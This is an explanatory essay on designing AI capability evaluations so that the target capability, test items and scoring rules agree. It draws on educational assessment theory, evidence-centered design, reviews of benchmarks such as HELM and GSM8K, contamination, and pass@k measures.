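# Designing AI capability evaluations so that the target, the test items and the scoring agree

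## Background: how education matches objectives, tests and marks

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Developers, customers and governments use such tests to learn whether a system can translate a contract, work out a proof or repair a program. The result is usually a number. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, gives a typical example in which a model answered 430 of 500 questions. People usually read such a number as a measure of something they cannot see directly, such as reasoning or coding ability, rather than as a fact about those 500 questions, and some use it to decide whether to deploy the system.

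Evaluators make three choices to produce such a number. First, they choose a target capability, which is what they want to measure, including its scope and conditions (testing specialists call this the construct). Second, they choose items, which are the questions or tasks they give the system, ranging from a multiple-choice question to a long piece of work. Third, they choose a scoring rule, which is the procedure that turns each response into a score.

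Suppose an advice agency wants to know whether a model can translate Portuguese rental contracts into English well enough for a tenant to rely on the result. This ability is the target. The items might be forty real contracts, and a bilingual lawyer might score each translation by checking that it keeps every duty and deadline. If a program instead scores each translation by counting the words it shares with a reference version, a translation that drops the word "not" from one clause will score almost as well, although the error could cost the tenant the deposit. The target and the items haven't changed, but the agency can no longer tell from the score whether a tenant could rely on the translation. The evaluation has lost agreement, which here means the match between target capability, items and scoring rule.

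### Constructive alignment

Teachers met this problem long before AI evaluators did. The educational psychologist John Biggs (1996), in *Enhancing Teaching through Constructive Alignment*, argued that the objectives of a course, its teaching and its assessment should all call for the same performance. If students are to be able to apply a theory, they should spend class time applying it, and the assessment should make them apply it again. He called the principle constructive alignment. "Constructive" refers to constructivism, a family of theories on which learners build knowledge through their own activity instead of receiving it ready-made. "Alignment" was already the instructional designers' word for matching tests to objectives. (In AI research the word means something else, the effort to make systems pursue what people intend, which is a good reason to say "agreement" when the subject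 is tests.)

*Constructive alignment in university teaching*, a later review by Biggs, describes the method as starting with the verb in each objective. The teacher writes the objective around one verb, or at most two, such as "explain", "apply" or "design". Students then do what the verb names in class, and the assessment task uses the same verb. For example, if a trainee teacher is to solve a discipline problem by applying a theory of motivation, the trainee works through a classroom case during the course, and the assessor then judges how well the trainee's solution deals with the problem. Everyday learning matches in the same way without anyone planning it, as when a learner driver's objective, lessons and test all consist of driving.

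Much of the practice of matching objectives, tests and marks goes back to the American educator Ralph Tyler. His 1949 book *Basic Principles of Curriculum and Instruction* divided course planning into setting objectives, selecting learning experiences, organizing them, and evaluating progress. Tyler also wanted an objective to name both a kind of behavior and the area of life in which the student would need it. Many current descriptions of AI capabilities would not meet this requirement.

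Exams often test a lower level of skill than the course objectives specify. For example, a philosophy course may aim to teach students to evaluate arguments, while its exam asks who first put forward a certain argument and what the textbook calls a certain fallacy. *The Impact of AI on Educational Assessment* (Stokkink, 2025) describes the revised version of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning objectives in six levels. "Remember", the lowest level, means retrieving knowledge from long-term memory, and "evaluate", the fifth, means making judgments by criteria and standards. Students who have memorized the lecture slides get full marks on this exam, and the lecturer reports that they can evaluate arguments, though nobody has seen them do it. Students also study for what earns marks, so when assessment is at a lower level than the objectives, the whole course sinks to that level, an effect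 Biggs calls backwash.

In the recall exam, a careful reader could spot the fault from the questions alone. The fault in his best example is harder to spot. A grade 11 ancient history class had to say how the reigns of Tutankhamun and Akhenaten were alike and how they differed. One student wrote out the life history of each king without comparing them. She received the highest mark in the class because the marking scheme gave credit for each point made, and she had made many. The mismatch was entirely in the scoring rule, so checking the question against the objective would not have revealed it, since both called for comparison.

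Biggs concludes from such cases that assessors should set a final grade by judging the whole performance against criteria published beforehand, and should keep point-by-point marks for feedback. He also rejects grading on a curve, which fixes in advance how many students get each grade. A curved grade shows how students ranked against each other, but not whether any of them met the objective.

The evidence that constructive alignment improves teaching is encouraging but rather weak. In the 1996 paper, Biggs describes a course for 82 working teachers in Hong Kong, who had to submit portfolios showing that psychology had changed how they taught. The top grade went to 37 percent of them, and the next grade to another 40 percent. But Biggs designed and taught the course himself, gives no figures for a comparison group, and grants that there may be many reasons for the result. His later review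 collects studies from other universities that found higher grades or more demanding student work, along with many reports based on users' own impressions. It also cites critics who see the method as a return to behaviorism or think it makes teaching rigid. He replies that teachers write the objectives and can choose open-ended verbs such as "design" or "hypothesize".

That dispute matters little for AI evaluation. Evaluators mostly test systems they have not taught, so the teaching part of the scheme does not apply. The task and the mark must still both require the performance stated in the objective, because otherwise the mark measures something else. This holds whether or not students learn more when teachers follow the scheme.

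### Validity belongs to a reading of the score

Testing specialists treat these faults as problems of validity. The usual definition comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The 2014 edition defines validity as how far evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use.

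Under this definition, each use of a test needs its own support, and the test by itself is neither valid nor invalid. The same mathematics test, with the same marks, may be a sound basis for placing pupils in next year's course and a poor basis for rating their teachers. Shepard (2016) defends the definition as the outcome of a century of argument and stresses that it treats interpretation and use as one idea, so a tester must consider what the scores mean and what they are good for together. In AI, a model's score on short programming exercises might well support the claim that it is better at such exercises than last year's model. The claim that it can safely operate a payroll system unsupervised would need much more evidence.

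Interpreting a test result requires an argument to support the interpretation. *Argument Substance and Argument Structure in Educational Assessment* (Mislevy, 2003) describes assessment as an inference from a student's work on a few tasks to that student's knowledge and skill in general. In its example, a student named Sue answers a logic puzzle correctly. Her answer is the data, the claim is that she is good at analytical reasoning, and the generalization that people who reason well tend to solve such puzzles connects the two. There may be rival explanations, such as that Sue guessed, and further facts can strengthen or weaken them. If she spent less than ten seconds on the puzzle, guessing looks more likely. *Implications of Evidence-Centered Design for Educational Testing* (Mislevy and Haertel, 2006) describes evidence-centered design, a method of building a test by working back from the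 claim to the evidence and tasks it needs.

Some theorists find this too loose. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter adopts this definition but acknowledges that scores alone cannot establish causes, because different causal structures can produce the same scores. For practical work, it returns to gathering evidence for an interpretation of the scores. Evaluators can still apply the causal view by asking whether a score would have risen if the system had improved only at the target.

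### Missing coverage and irrelevant difficulty

An interpretation of a test score can be wrong because the test covers too little of the target or because it also measures something else. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, gave the standard account of these threats in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), where he called them construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. Plainer names are missing coverage and irrelevant difficulty.

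Missing coverage means that no item tests some part of the target. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a set of items labelled "coding ability" that asks only for short Python functions and so leaves out debugging, system design and code review. Mislevy discusses children who have learned to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column. Such a child correctly works out 885 − 221 as 664, but also gets 664 for 821 − 285, where the correct answer is 536. The rule gives wrong answers only when a problem requires borrowing, so the child gets everything right on a test without borrowing. A teacher who reads that score as "can subtract" is wrong about roughly the hardest part of subtraction.

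Irrelevant difficulty means that something other than the target affects the scores. Mislevy imagines a German chemistry major who writes a paragraph in English about combustion. An English teacher would judge only the language, and a chemistry teacher would judge only the science. The target determines which features of the paragraph count as evidence. If the chemistry teacher deducts marks for clumsy sentences, or sets the question in English so dense that the student misreads it, the mark drops, and anyone who takes it for a measure of chemistry will underrate a competent chemist. Messick gives the same type of case, a knowledge test on which people with limited English score too low.

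The effect can also raise scores. Messick calls this irrelevant easiness, and one of his examples is a sight-reading test in which the musician already knows the piece. Outside help can do the same. Stokkink considers students who let an AI tool improve the English of a report. The tool doesn't harm the assessment if the objective is to analyze a system, but if the objective is to write to academic standards, it may have done part of the work the assessor wanted to see from the student.

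Whether a feature of a task is irrelevant depends on the target, and people can disagree in good faith about where the target ends. American mathematics teachers, for example, had adopted a broad goal called "mathematical power", which included skill in communicating mathematical ideas. That skill would seem irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge alone. Messick calls the question of what is irrelevant "tricky and contentious", and thinks the answer depends on how good the arguments are for counting a given skill as part of the target. An evaluator who has left the target vague has no basis for such arguments. Messick also holds that both threats are present to some degree in every assessment, so a test can leave out parts of the target while also measuring things outside it.

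### Reliability

Scores can be stable even when either threat is present. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook chapter, defines reliability broadly as consistency over replications of a measurement procedure. In *Test Reliability*, Livingston (2018) lists the occasion, the edition of the test, and the person who scores the responses as things that may vary between replications.

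Classical test theory puts this in a short formula. It writes an observed score X as T + E, where T is the average that a test taker would get over endless repetitions of the procedure, with no learning in between, and E is the chance error of a single sitting. If the errors are unrelated to T, the variance of the observed scores across a group is var(T) + var(E), and the reliability coefficient is the share that comes from T:

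reliability = var(T) / var(X)

With a variance of 80 in T and 20 in E, the coefficient is 0.8. Specialists call T the "true score", a misleading name because T is only a long-run average. Anything that shifts a test taker's score the same way at every sitting goes into T and counts as consistency. The German chemist's weak English lowers the score at every sitting, and the child with the faulty subtraction rule gets full marks on any number of tests that don't require borrowing. In both cases the scores are consistent, but the obvious interpretation of them is false.

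Stanford AIMS Lab gives a hypothetical AI example, a coding benchmark (a fixed set of items for comparing models) whose rankings barely change between runs. Its makers took the items from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top models are exactly those that had the site in their training data. The benchmark is highly reliable, but it measures memory for particular solutions rather than coding ability. Adding more items from the same site would reduce the margin of error without changing what the benchmark measures.

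Valid interpretation also depends on consistent scores. If a system passes an item today and fails it tomorrow for no identifiable reason, a single run is weak support for any interpretation. Decisions that are harder to reverse require more consistency. However, long, open-ended tasks that people grade by judgment usually give less consistent scores than multiple-choice questions, though they are often much closer to the performance being evaluated. An evaluator who cares only about consistency will therefore tend to choose recall exams.

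A hypothetical firm is deciding whether to let a coding agent (an AI system that reads, edits and runs code on its own) merge small bug fixes into the firm's Python code without human review. Before a test score can help with that decision, the firm has to specify which repairs the agent must be able to make, choose bugs to test it on, and decide what counts as a fix.

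## Evidence-centered design and how existing benchmarks measure up to it

Those three decisions depend on one another, and evidence-centered design gives an order for making them. Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond introduced the method for educational tests in 2003. In *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, Mislevy and Riconscente (2005) recommend starting with the argument that the test should support, and only then working out tasks, scores and rubrics (written criteria for grading open responses).

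### Five layers of work

The method divides the work into five layers, each of which supplies material for the next. In the first, domain analysis, designers collect what teachers, practitioners and researchers know about the subject: which work they value, in what situations they do it, and how they recognize good work. They also have to decide what the skill consists of, because different theories lead to different tests. In mathematics, a strict behaviorist would test whether pupils can carry out set procedures, while someone who thinks of learning as information processing would look for patterns of reasoning that reveal a common misconception.

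In domain modeling, designers turn this material into an argument in ordinary language. This argument has the same parts as the one about Sue's logic puzzle: a claim, data, a reason that connects them, and rival explanations.

Designers look for such explanations before anyone writes an item by filling in a form called a design pattern. Mislevy and Haertel show one from BioKIDS, a school science project, for the skill of building a scientific explanation from evidence. Every task of this type must involve some evidence and a claim, but the amount of prompting may vary. The form also lists other skills a pupil may need, such as knowledge of the subject. Designers choose whether to take each one for granted, measure it too, or keep it out of the task. Any skill they overlook could add irrelevant difficulty.

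Some choices at this stage involve trade-offs, such as how precisely to define a problem. A well-defined problem gives good evidence of how students carry out a procedure, but little evidence of how they work out what the problem is. An ill-defined problem can provide that evidence, but a student who can't get started leaves almost nothing to score.

Designers then turn the argument into the conceptual assessment framework, a set of specifications detailed enough to build the test from. In assessment implementation, they write the tasks, prepare rubrics with examples, and program any automatic scoring. Assessment delivery consists of selecting a task, presenting it, recording and scoring the response, and adding the score to what the tester already knows about the person. In an adaptive test, the updated estimate also determines which task comes next. Designers usually go back and forth between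 these layers.

### The models that specify a test

The specifications are several connected models. One of them, the student model, lists what the test should measure. If a school wants to know whether pupils can calculate with fractions, the student model might have one variable for overall skill with fractions, or separate variables for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing them. One variable may be enough for a pass-or-fail decision, but a teacher planning next week's lessons needs more detail.

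The task model takes this list and describes situations in which pupils can show the skill, including the materials they get and the form of their response. Arieli-Attali, Ward and colleagues (2019) write in *The Expanded Evidence-Centered Design (e-ECD) for Learning and Assessment Systems* that tasks should draw out the relevant behaviors "and only them," so a fractions problem shouldn't be hard to read. Whether pupils may use a formula sheet also depends on the target. The sheet would give away part of the answer if pupils should know the formulas by heart, but withholding it would add irrelevant difficulty if they only need to apply them.

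The presentation model specifies how a task reaches the pupil, for example on paper, on a screen or as a hands-on activity. The pupil's response then goes to the evidence model, which has two parts. The evaluation part turns each response into one or more scores, such as whether the pupil found a common denominator and whether the final answer is right. The measurement part combines the scores from all the tasks into an estimate of each variable in the student model.

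A small invented calculation shows what the measurement part does. Before the test, a teacher gives a pupil a 50 percent chance of having mastered the addition of fractions. Pupils who have mastered it answer a certain problem correctly 90 percent of the time, and the others do so 20 percent of the time. After one correct answer, the chance of mastery becomes

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

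If pupils without the skill could get the problem right 60 percent of the time, perhaps by guessing among a few options, the same correct answer would raise the chance that a pupil has the skill only to 0.60. A correct answer is therefore strong evidence of the skill only when pupils who lack it seldom answer correctly.

Finally, the assembly model determines the number and mix of tasks and how accurate each estimate has to be. Ten addition problems and one division problem would give a fairly precise estimate for addition but almost no information about division, and the average over all eleven would not show this difference.

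Mislevy and Haertel consider the objection that evidence-centered design only gives new names to what testers already do. They concede that researchers have developed new kinds of tasks and scoring without the method, and that its terms might just slow people down on an established test. But they reply that specialists on an established test know their own jobs while the connections between those jobs stay implicit, so a change that improves one part can damage another. They expect larger gains for new kinds of tests, where designers have no working procedure to copy. They support this with examples but do not compare tests built with and without the method. Arieli-Attali and colleagues likewise see the main advantage in tests of complex skills and in simulations, where it is hard to tell which of the many recorded actions bear on the skill. Evaluating an AI agent in a code repository is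 much more like running a simulation than giving a multiple-choice exam.

### The translation to AI benchmarks

In *ECBD* (Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design), Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to benchmarks for language models. They renamed some of its parts because "model" and "task" already have other meanings in AI research.

| Model in educational testing | Module for AI benchmarks | What designers decide |
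|---|---|---|
| Student model | Capability | What to measure, and how to define it |
| Task model | Content | Which items are available |
| Presentation model | Adaptation | How to instruct, prompt or tune the tested system |
| Assembly model | Assembly | Which of the available items to use, and how many |
| Evidence model | Evidence | How to score each response and combine the scores |

Designers state the benchmark's intended use before they work on any of the modules. They specify which systems they mean to test, who will use the results, and how those people should interpret and act on them. Liu and colleagues warn that designers who skip this step tend to choose whatever is convenient or customary, and end up with a benchmark that serves no particular purpose.

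The firm considering a coding agent can state in a few lines how it intends to use an evaluation. It will test the agent as it would run at the firm, and the engineering manager will use the result to decide whether the agent may merge small Python bug fixes without human review. That statement narrows the choice of evaluation. A ranking of coding agents would help if the manager had to pick one of several, but even the top-ranked agent may not be good enough to work unreviewed.

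For each module, designers then have to describe their choice, justify it, and support the justification with evidence. Suppose they score summaries by counting the words shared with a reference summary. The description states the formula. The justification might be that a good summary will share more words with the reference than a poor one. To support this, they could check whether the counts rise and fall with people's ratings of the same summaries. Liu and colleagues put these requirements into a 20-item worksheet, which outsiders can also use to examine a finished benchmark.

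Reading items closely can provide evidence about them. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 study, led by Su Lin Blodgett, of benchmarks meant to detect stereotyping. One item included the sentence that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim. A model may choose this sentence over an altered version simply because it is true, so the choice is poor evidence of stereotyping.

The adaptation module has to handle more than the presentation model did in schools, because some language models respond badly to certain prompt formats. A low score may then reflect the format rather than the capability. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, draw a similar conclusion from work on automated essay scoring. They treat the prompt as an assessment task and argue that its writer should specify in advance what an adequate output looks like.

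### Three benchmarks under the worksheet

Liu and colleagues tried the worksheet on three well-known benchmarks. BoolQ (2019) is a set of yes-or-no questions that real users typed. SuperGLUE (2019) combines eight existing datasets, including BoolQ, to measure "general language understanding". HELM (2022) began with fifteen existing datasets, also including BoolQ, and was meant to assess language models "in their totality". For each benchmark, one researcher filled in the worksheet from the paper that introduced it, and at least two others checked the answers.

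None of the papers said much about who should use the scores or for what, and HELM explicitly left those decisions to users. The targets were often unclear too. SuperGLUE brought in abilities such as causal reasoning without defining them or explaining how they contribute to general language understanding. HELM used "accuracy" as an umbrella term for the usual accuracy-like metrics. This defines the target by the scoring rule, so there is no way to check whether the rule measures the target well.

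The clearest failure is HELM's use of BoolQ questions to measure social bias, among other things. BoolQ's creators had not designed the questions for that purpose, and Liu and colleagues found no explanation of why they would reveal bias and no evidence that they do. HELM scored bias by counting words in a model's output that HELM's creators associated with demographic groups, such as "gomez" for Hispanic people, and comparing the counts with an equal share for every group. The HELM paper listed the words but gave little reason for choosing those groups or for treating equal shares as the unbiased result. The scoring rule also suits BoolQ poorly, because a model that answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" or "no" produces no surnames to count.

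The papers also gave little justification for their other choices. HELM gave every model the same five worked examples for a given dataset, whereas BoolQ and SuperGLUE left the prompting or tuning to whoever ran the test, so two teams could report SuperGLUE scores from quite different procedures. HELM used at most 1,000 items from each dataset but did not describe exactly how it selected them. All three benchmarks relied on automatic scoring, and where the papers defended a metric at all, they mostly called it standard or said that they had followed earlier work. Liu and colleagues found that almost no evidence had been gathered to show that a scoring rule captured its target.

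Liu and colleagues examined only three benchmarks, a small sample, and read only the papers that introduced them, not their websites or code. They may have missed justifications published elsewhere. But they did establish that those papers don't explain why the scores should mean what their labels suggest.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for similar weaknesses on a much larger scale. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, covering machine learning from 2018 to 2024 and language processing from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened the titles and abstracts, leaving 522. Finally, 29 expert reviewers read those papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

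One reviewer coded each paper for its target, items, scoring and claims. To check the coding, a second reviewer independently coded a random 46 of the papers. Bean and colleagues measured the consistency between the two with the formula

κ = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where p is the share of papers on which both gave the same answer and k is the number of possible answers. A value of 1 means that they always matched, and 0 means that they matched no more often than if both had picked answers at random. The average over 30 questions was 0.52, which is moderate, but the values for individual questions differed widely. (Where reviewers could tick several answers, a partial overlap counted as a match.)

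| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Consistency between reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Authors define the target | 78.2% | 0.07 |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition | 0.32 |
| Convenience sampling only | 12.3% | 0.12 |
| Convenience sampling in part | a further 27.0% | 0.12 |
| Exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% | 0.51 |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not reported |
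| Authors present evidence of validity | 53.4% | 0.31 |

The first row of the table shows that 78.2 percent of papers defined their target, but the last column shows that the two reviewers agreed on this only 54 percent of the time. If each had said yes to a random 78 percent of papers, they would have agreed more often, about 66 percent of the time. So few papers were coded twice that the gap between 54 and 66 percent may be due to chance. Still, the 78.2 percent figure depends heavily on what each reviewer was willing to call a definition. The fact that specialists answering the same question about the same paper disagreed so often is perhaps more informative than the figure itself.

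Even a clearly defined target may have other definitions in use. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested target. They advise authors to state which definition they chose and what it excludes, for instance that repeating a memorized answer does not count as reasoning. In 61.2 percent of the benchmarks, the target combined several abilities. A single total score for such a target can stay the same while one ability improves and another gets worse.

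Convenience sampling, which means choosing items because they are easy to get, can leave out part of the target without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The questions therefore use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so they don't test how well a model handles awkward ones. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 42.6 percent took at least some of their items from earlier benchmarks, and fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

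Exact matching gives credit only if the response is identical to the stored answer. It was the only scoring rule for 40.7 percent of the benchmarks. This is not necessarily a flaw, since exact matching suits questions with one short answer. It becomes a problem when the target covers more than exact matching can score, or when a model loses credit for writing a correct answer in the wrong format. Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately whether models can follow the format.

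The shortage of statistics is easier to judge, because without an estimate of uncertainty a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead on a few hundred items reflects a better model or luck. Only about one paper in six offered such an estimate or a statistical test. But the reviewers seldom found claims that went beyond a paper's own definition, judging them consistent with its scope 435 times and inconsistent 18 times. This suggests that weaknesses are more common in how benchmarks turn a definition into items and scoring rules than in the conclusions papers draw.

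The review covers only papers accepted at major conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those published in specialist journals, such as medical ones. The automatic screening may also have dropped some relevant papers. In a check on 50 papers, it wrongly excluded one of the nine that belonged in the review. Later or commercial evaluations may be better or worse than those the percentages describe.

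### GSM8K as a worked case

Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics word problems with short numerical answers. They approve of much of it, including the newly written problems, the explanation that these need only basic arithmetic, and the comparison of models over several runs with standard deviations.

Bean and colleagues' main criticism is that a single score does not show why a model failed. The GSM8K paper attributes the benchmark's difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so they suggest rating how much each problem demands of either skill. Arithmetic is another possible cause of failure. The GSM8K paper recognizes this and gives its own model a calculator, but the calculator is not part of the benchmark, so later scores could differ because of the setup. One remedy would be to let the model answer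 with an expression such as 12 × 7 + 5 and have the scoring program calculate the result, so that a model that reasoned correctly would not lose the point through a multiplication error.

The benchmark also had weak protection against contamination, which is a system's exposure to test items or their answers during training. Bean and colleagues would have kept some problems secret and added a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find and remove benchmark files from training data. Models did significantly worse on similar new problems written by other researchers, which probably means that contamination had raised scores on the originals. Bean and colleagues would also have tested models on reworded questions and analyzed the models' errors.

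They still call GSM8K "generally valid" for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but they are more doubtful when people read the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general. The items and the scoring rule are the same under both readings, but fit the narrower target much better.

### Official guidance and the danger of checklists

Governments have begun to recommend the same order of work. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), which describes a four-stage method for building an assessment from an organization's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The organization tests its system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" tied to the concepts it wants to measure. NIST took comments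 until October 6, so the final version may differ.

A commentator in Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, welcomed this order but warned that in any established framework, questions tend to turn into checkboxes, and staff become good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Liu and colleagues foresaw the same danger for their worksheet. They also admit that the documentation and experiments it calls for could be expensive enough to deter people from building benchmarks. They argue that the benefits outweigh the costs, and the worksheet says that it "is not a checklist" and that nobody has to answer every question perfectly.

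Bean and colleagues, by contrast, call their own list a checklist, but they do not expect any benchmark to satisfy every point. They advise authors to print the completed list as an appendix and explain each item they skipped. This is a more practical safeguard than a notice on a form, because readers can judge the explanations, whereas a notice will hardly stop a hurried team from filling in the form mechanically. Ticked items need explanations too. If two expert reviewers often cannot agree on whether a paper defines its target, readers learn very little from a tick beside "define the phenomenon" unless the definition is printed next to it.

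## How an evaluation target differs from a learning objective

Mislevy and his colleagues designed their method for testing people, who have usually taken a course. Benchmark designers can rename the student model, as Liu and colleagues did, but an AI system still differs from a student in ways that affect how designers should write and score the items.

### A claim about a system that nobody is teaching

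A learning objective states what someone should be able to do by the end of a course. A target capability is a claim about what a system can do, whether or not anyone wants it to do that. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, list abilities that matter for safety, such as writing effective phishing emails, designing new toxic molecules and helping people develop pathogens, none of which a school would set as a learning objective.

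When a test measures a hazardous ability, the serious mistake is to underrate the system. A student who gets too low a mark can complain, but if a test underrates a model's skill with toxins, the developer may release the model without safeguards. Hazardous abilities also matter at lower levels of reliability. Nobody would rely on a translator who gets one contract in ten right, but Harding and Sharadin point out that a model producing hate speech in even a single situation may be a concern.

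Burden argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) that evaluation is fundamentally prediction. Universities use admission tests because they expect the scores to indicate how applicants will do later, and evaluators test a system to learn how it will behave in deployment. Evaluators therefore have to specify in the target which future tasks the prediction covers.

An evaluation also doesn't have to support teaching. In a course, marks tell students what to work on, which is why Biggs kept point-by-point marks for feedback. An evaluator who only wants to know what a system can do can keep the items secret permanently or use tasks that would make poor lessons. But evaluators usually don't know what the developer trained the system on, so they can't be sure a problem is new to it, as a teacher who knows what the class has covered can.

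### The test taker is a configuration

A language model is, at its core, a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every possible next token. Generating text also requires a program that splits the input into tokens and a procedure for choosing among the scored ones. Companies often add hidden instructions, content filters and tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", or scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps.

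Researchers disagree about how much of this to call "the model". Harding and Sharadin count only the core function and treat everything else as conditions of the test, like the lighting in an exam room. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) similarly propose, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, that evaluators record the system's identity, such as its version and any fine-tuning, separately from its operating context, including settings, tools and computing budget. Van Duijn and colleagues stress that an ability missing from the bare model may appear in the larger system. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking.

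Whether an evaluation covers the model alone or the whole product can reverse its conclusion. Suppose a content filter catches every harmful answer a model produces. The product can't give harmful answers, but the model can, and so anyone who obtains the model without the filter can get them. For the firm with the coding agent, the system to test is the agent as the firm will run it. If the firm later changes the prompt or the supplier replaces the model, the old score describes a system the firm no longer uses.

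### What an exam takes for granted about people

Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well on humans. The dog scores zero, partly because it can't read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. With language models, the risk is often the opposite, that they do well on a human exam without having what a good score indicates in a human.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why short exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to expose the mistake.

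Their formal version treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and H is the set of interpretations that humans hold. A keystone set S is a smallest set of examples for which the following is true:

if f is in H, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who gets all of S right must therefore have understood the concept. This inference holds only for interpretations in H. A model with an interpretation outside H could get all of S right and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

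"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, released in 2024 and early 2025, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40 percent of the time when asked to produce an example of the concept, and equally often when asked to edit one. The reported failure rate for classifying examples is 55 percent, but that rate is scaled so that random guessing scores 100, which means the models got about 28 percent of those questions wrong. One model correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognized that they didn't rhyme.

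The experiment's weak point is its use of definitions as keystones. Teachers complain about recall exams because students can recite definitions they can't apply, so people would probably show some of this gap too, though the rhyming example is harder to explain that way. The models are also old, but *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gives examples of elementary tasks that are straightforward for people and that recent models from several developers still fail. These examples show that some failures remain in systems that can do far harder things, though not how common they are in ordinary use.

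This matters most for skills that an exam leaves out because every candidate has them. A medical licensing exam doesn't check whether candidates can copy a patient's name correctly or tell which of two dates is earlier, since everyone who reaches the exam can do both. If a model will do work that depends on such skills, the evaluator has to test them directly.

The same caution applies to links between broad abilities. In people, reasoning tends to correlate with working memory and other abilities, and psychologists have an established theory of how they are related. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, calls it a "non-trivial assumption" that these relations also hold for language models. He would still start from the human theory and revise it where models differ, because readers will take a word like "reasoning"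 in its human sense anyway. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) is more critical, and lists the use of benchmarks meant for humans among the assumptions that may hold research back. Freiesleben's proposal seems reasonable for deciding what a target means, provided evaluators don't use the human theory as an excuse to leave items out. Evaluators can also check the theory more easily than psychologists can, since one model can take hundreds of tests.

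### Contamination

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. That text may well include a published benchmark and its answers, so evaluators can't treat leaks as exceptions, as schools can with exams. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this problem, called contamination, with a man named Kevin, who has to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin has already seen all the vases with their labels, a perfect score shows only that he recognizes these vases. They also cite researchers who found that GPT-4 had largely memorized a well-known set of test items about cause and effect.

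Contamination makes the score uninformative, but it doesn't show that the system lacks the ability. Kevin, for example, might also be an expert. In the earlier example about fractions, a correct answer was good evidence only because pupils without the skill seldom gave one. If those pupils had memorized the answer and got it right as often as the skilled pupils, a correct answer would not change the teacher's estimate.

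An obvious remedy for memorization is to change the items, but it is hard to say how much rewording makes a memorized problem new. Whether memorization matters depends on the target. An auctioneer who handles only vases that Kevin has seen before could safely employ him. Software firms are rarely in that position, because most of the bugs they need to fix are new. A bug in a popular public library may have been in the agent's training data together with its fix, so a firm would probably learn more by testing the agent on an unpublished bug from its own code.

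### Copies and retries

A "true score" is the average score a test-taker would get over endless independent repetitions of the same test. For people, this is only a thought experiment, because they remember previous sittings. Evaluators can come quite close to it with an AI system by repeatedly restarting it with an empty memory and giving it the same item.

They then have to decide what counts as success. Suppose a system has the same chance p of solving an item on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over k attempts,

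pass@k, the chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k, the chance of success every time = p^k

If a system has a probability p of 0.7 of solving each item on any attempt, then over four attempts pass@k is about 0.99 and pass^k about 0.24. A system that always solves 70 percent of the items and never solves the rest also averages 70 percent on a single run, but both of its measures stay at 0.70 however often the evaluator repeats the test. Repeating the test therefore lets the evaluator tell whether failures come from chance or from particular items.

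Pass@k is often the right measure for a hazardous ability, because someone with bad intentions can keep trying until an attempt works, provided they can tell when one has. When an agent merges code without review, nobody picks out the attempts that work, so the firm needs a measure closer to pass^k. *Humanity's First Exam* compares the two measures over four attempts. It also applies them to families of closely related questions, so that a model gets full credit for consistency only if it solves every variant every time.

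*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a capability by the probability of success. A model can do a task if its chance of success is above a threshold δ, and can't if the chance is below some tiny value ε. This stops a lucky guess from counting as a capability, but an evaluator still has to choose δ, and a sensible value for drafting emails would be far too low for merging code without review.

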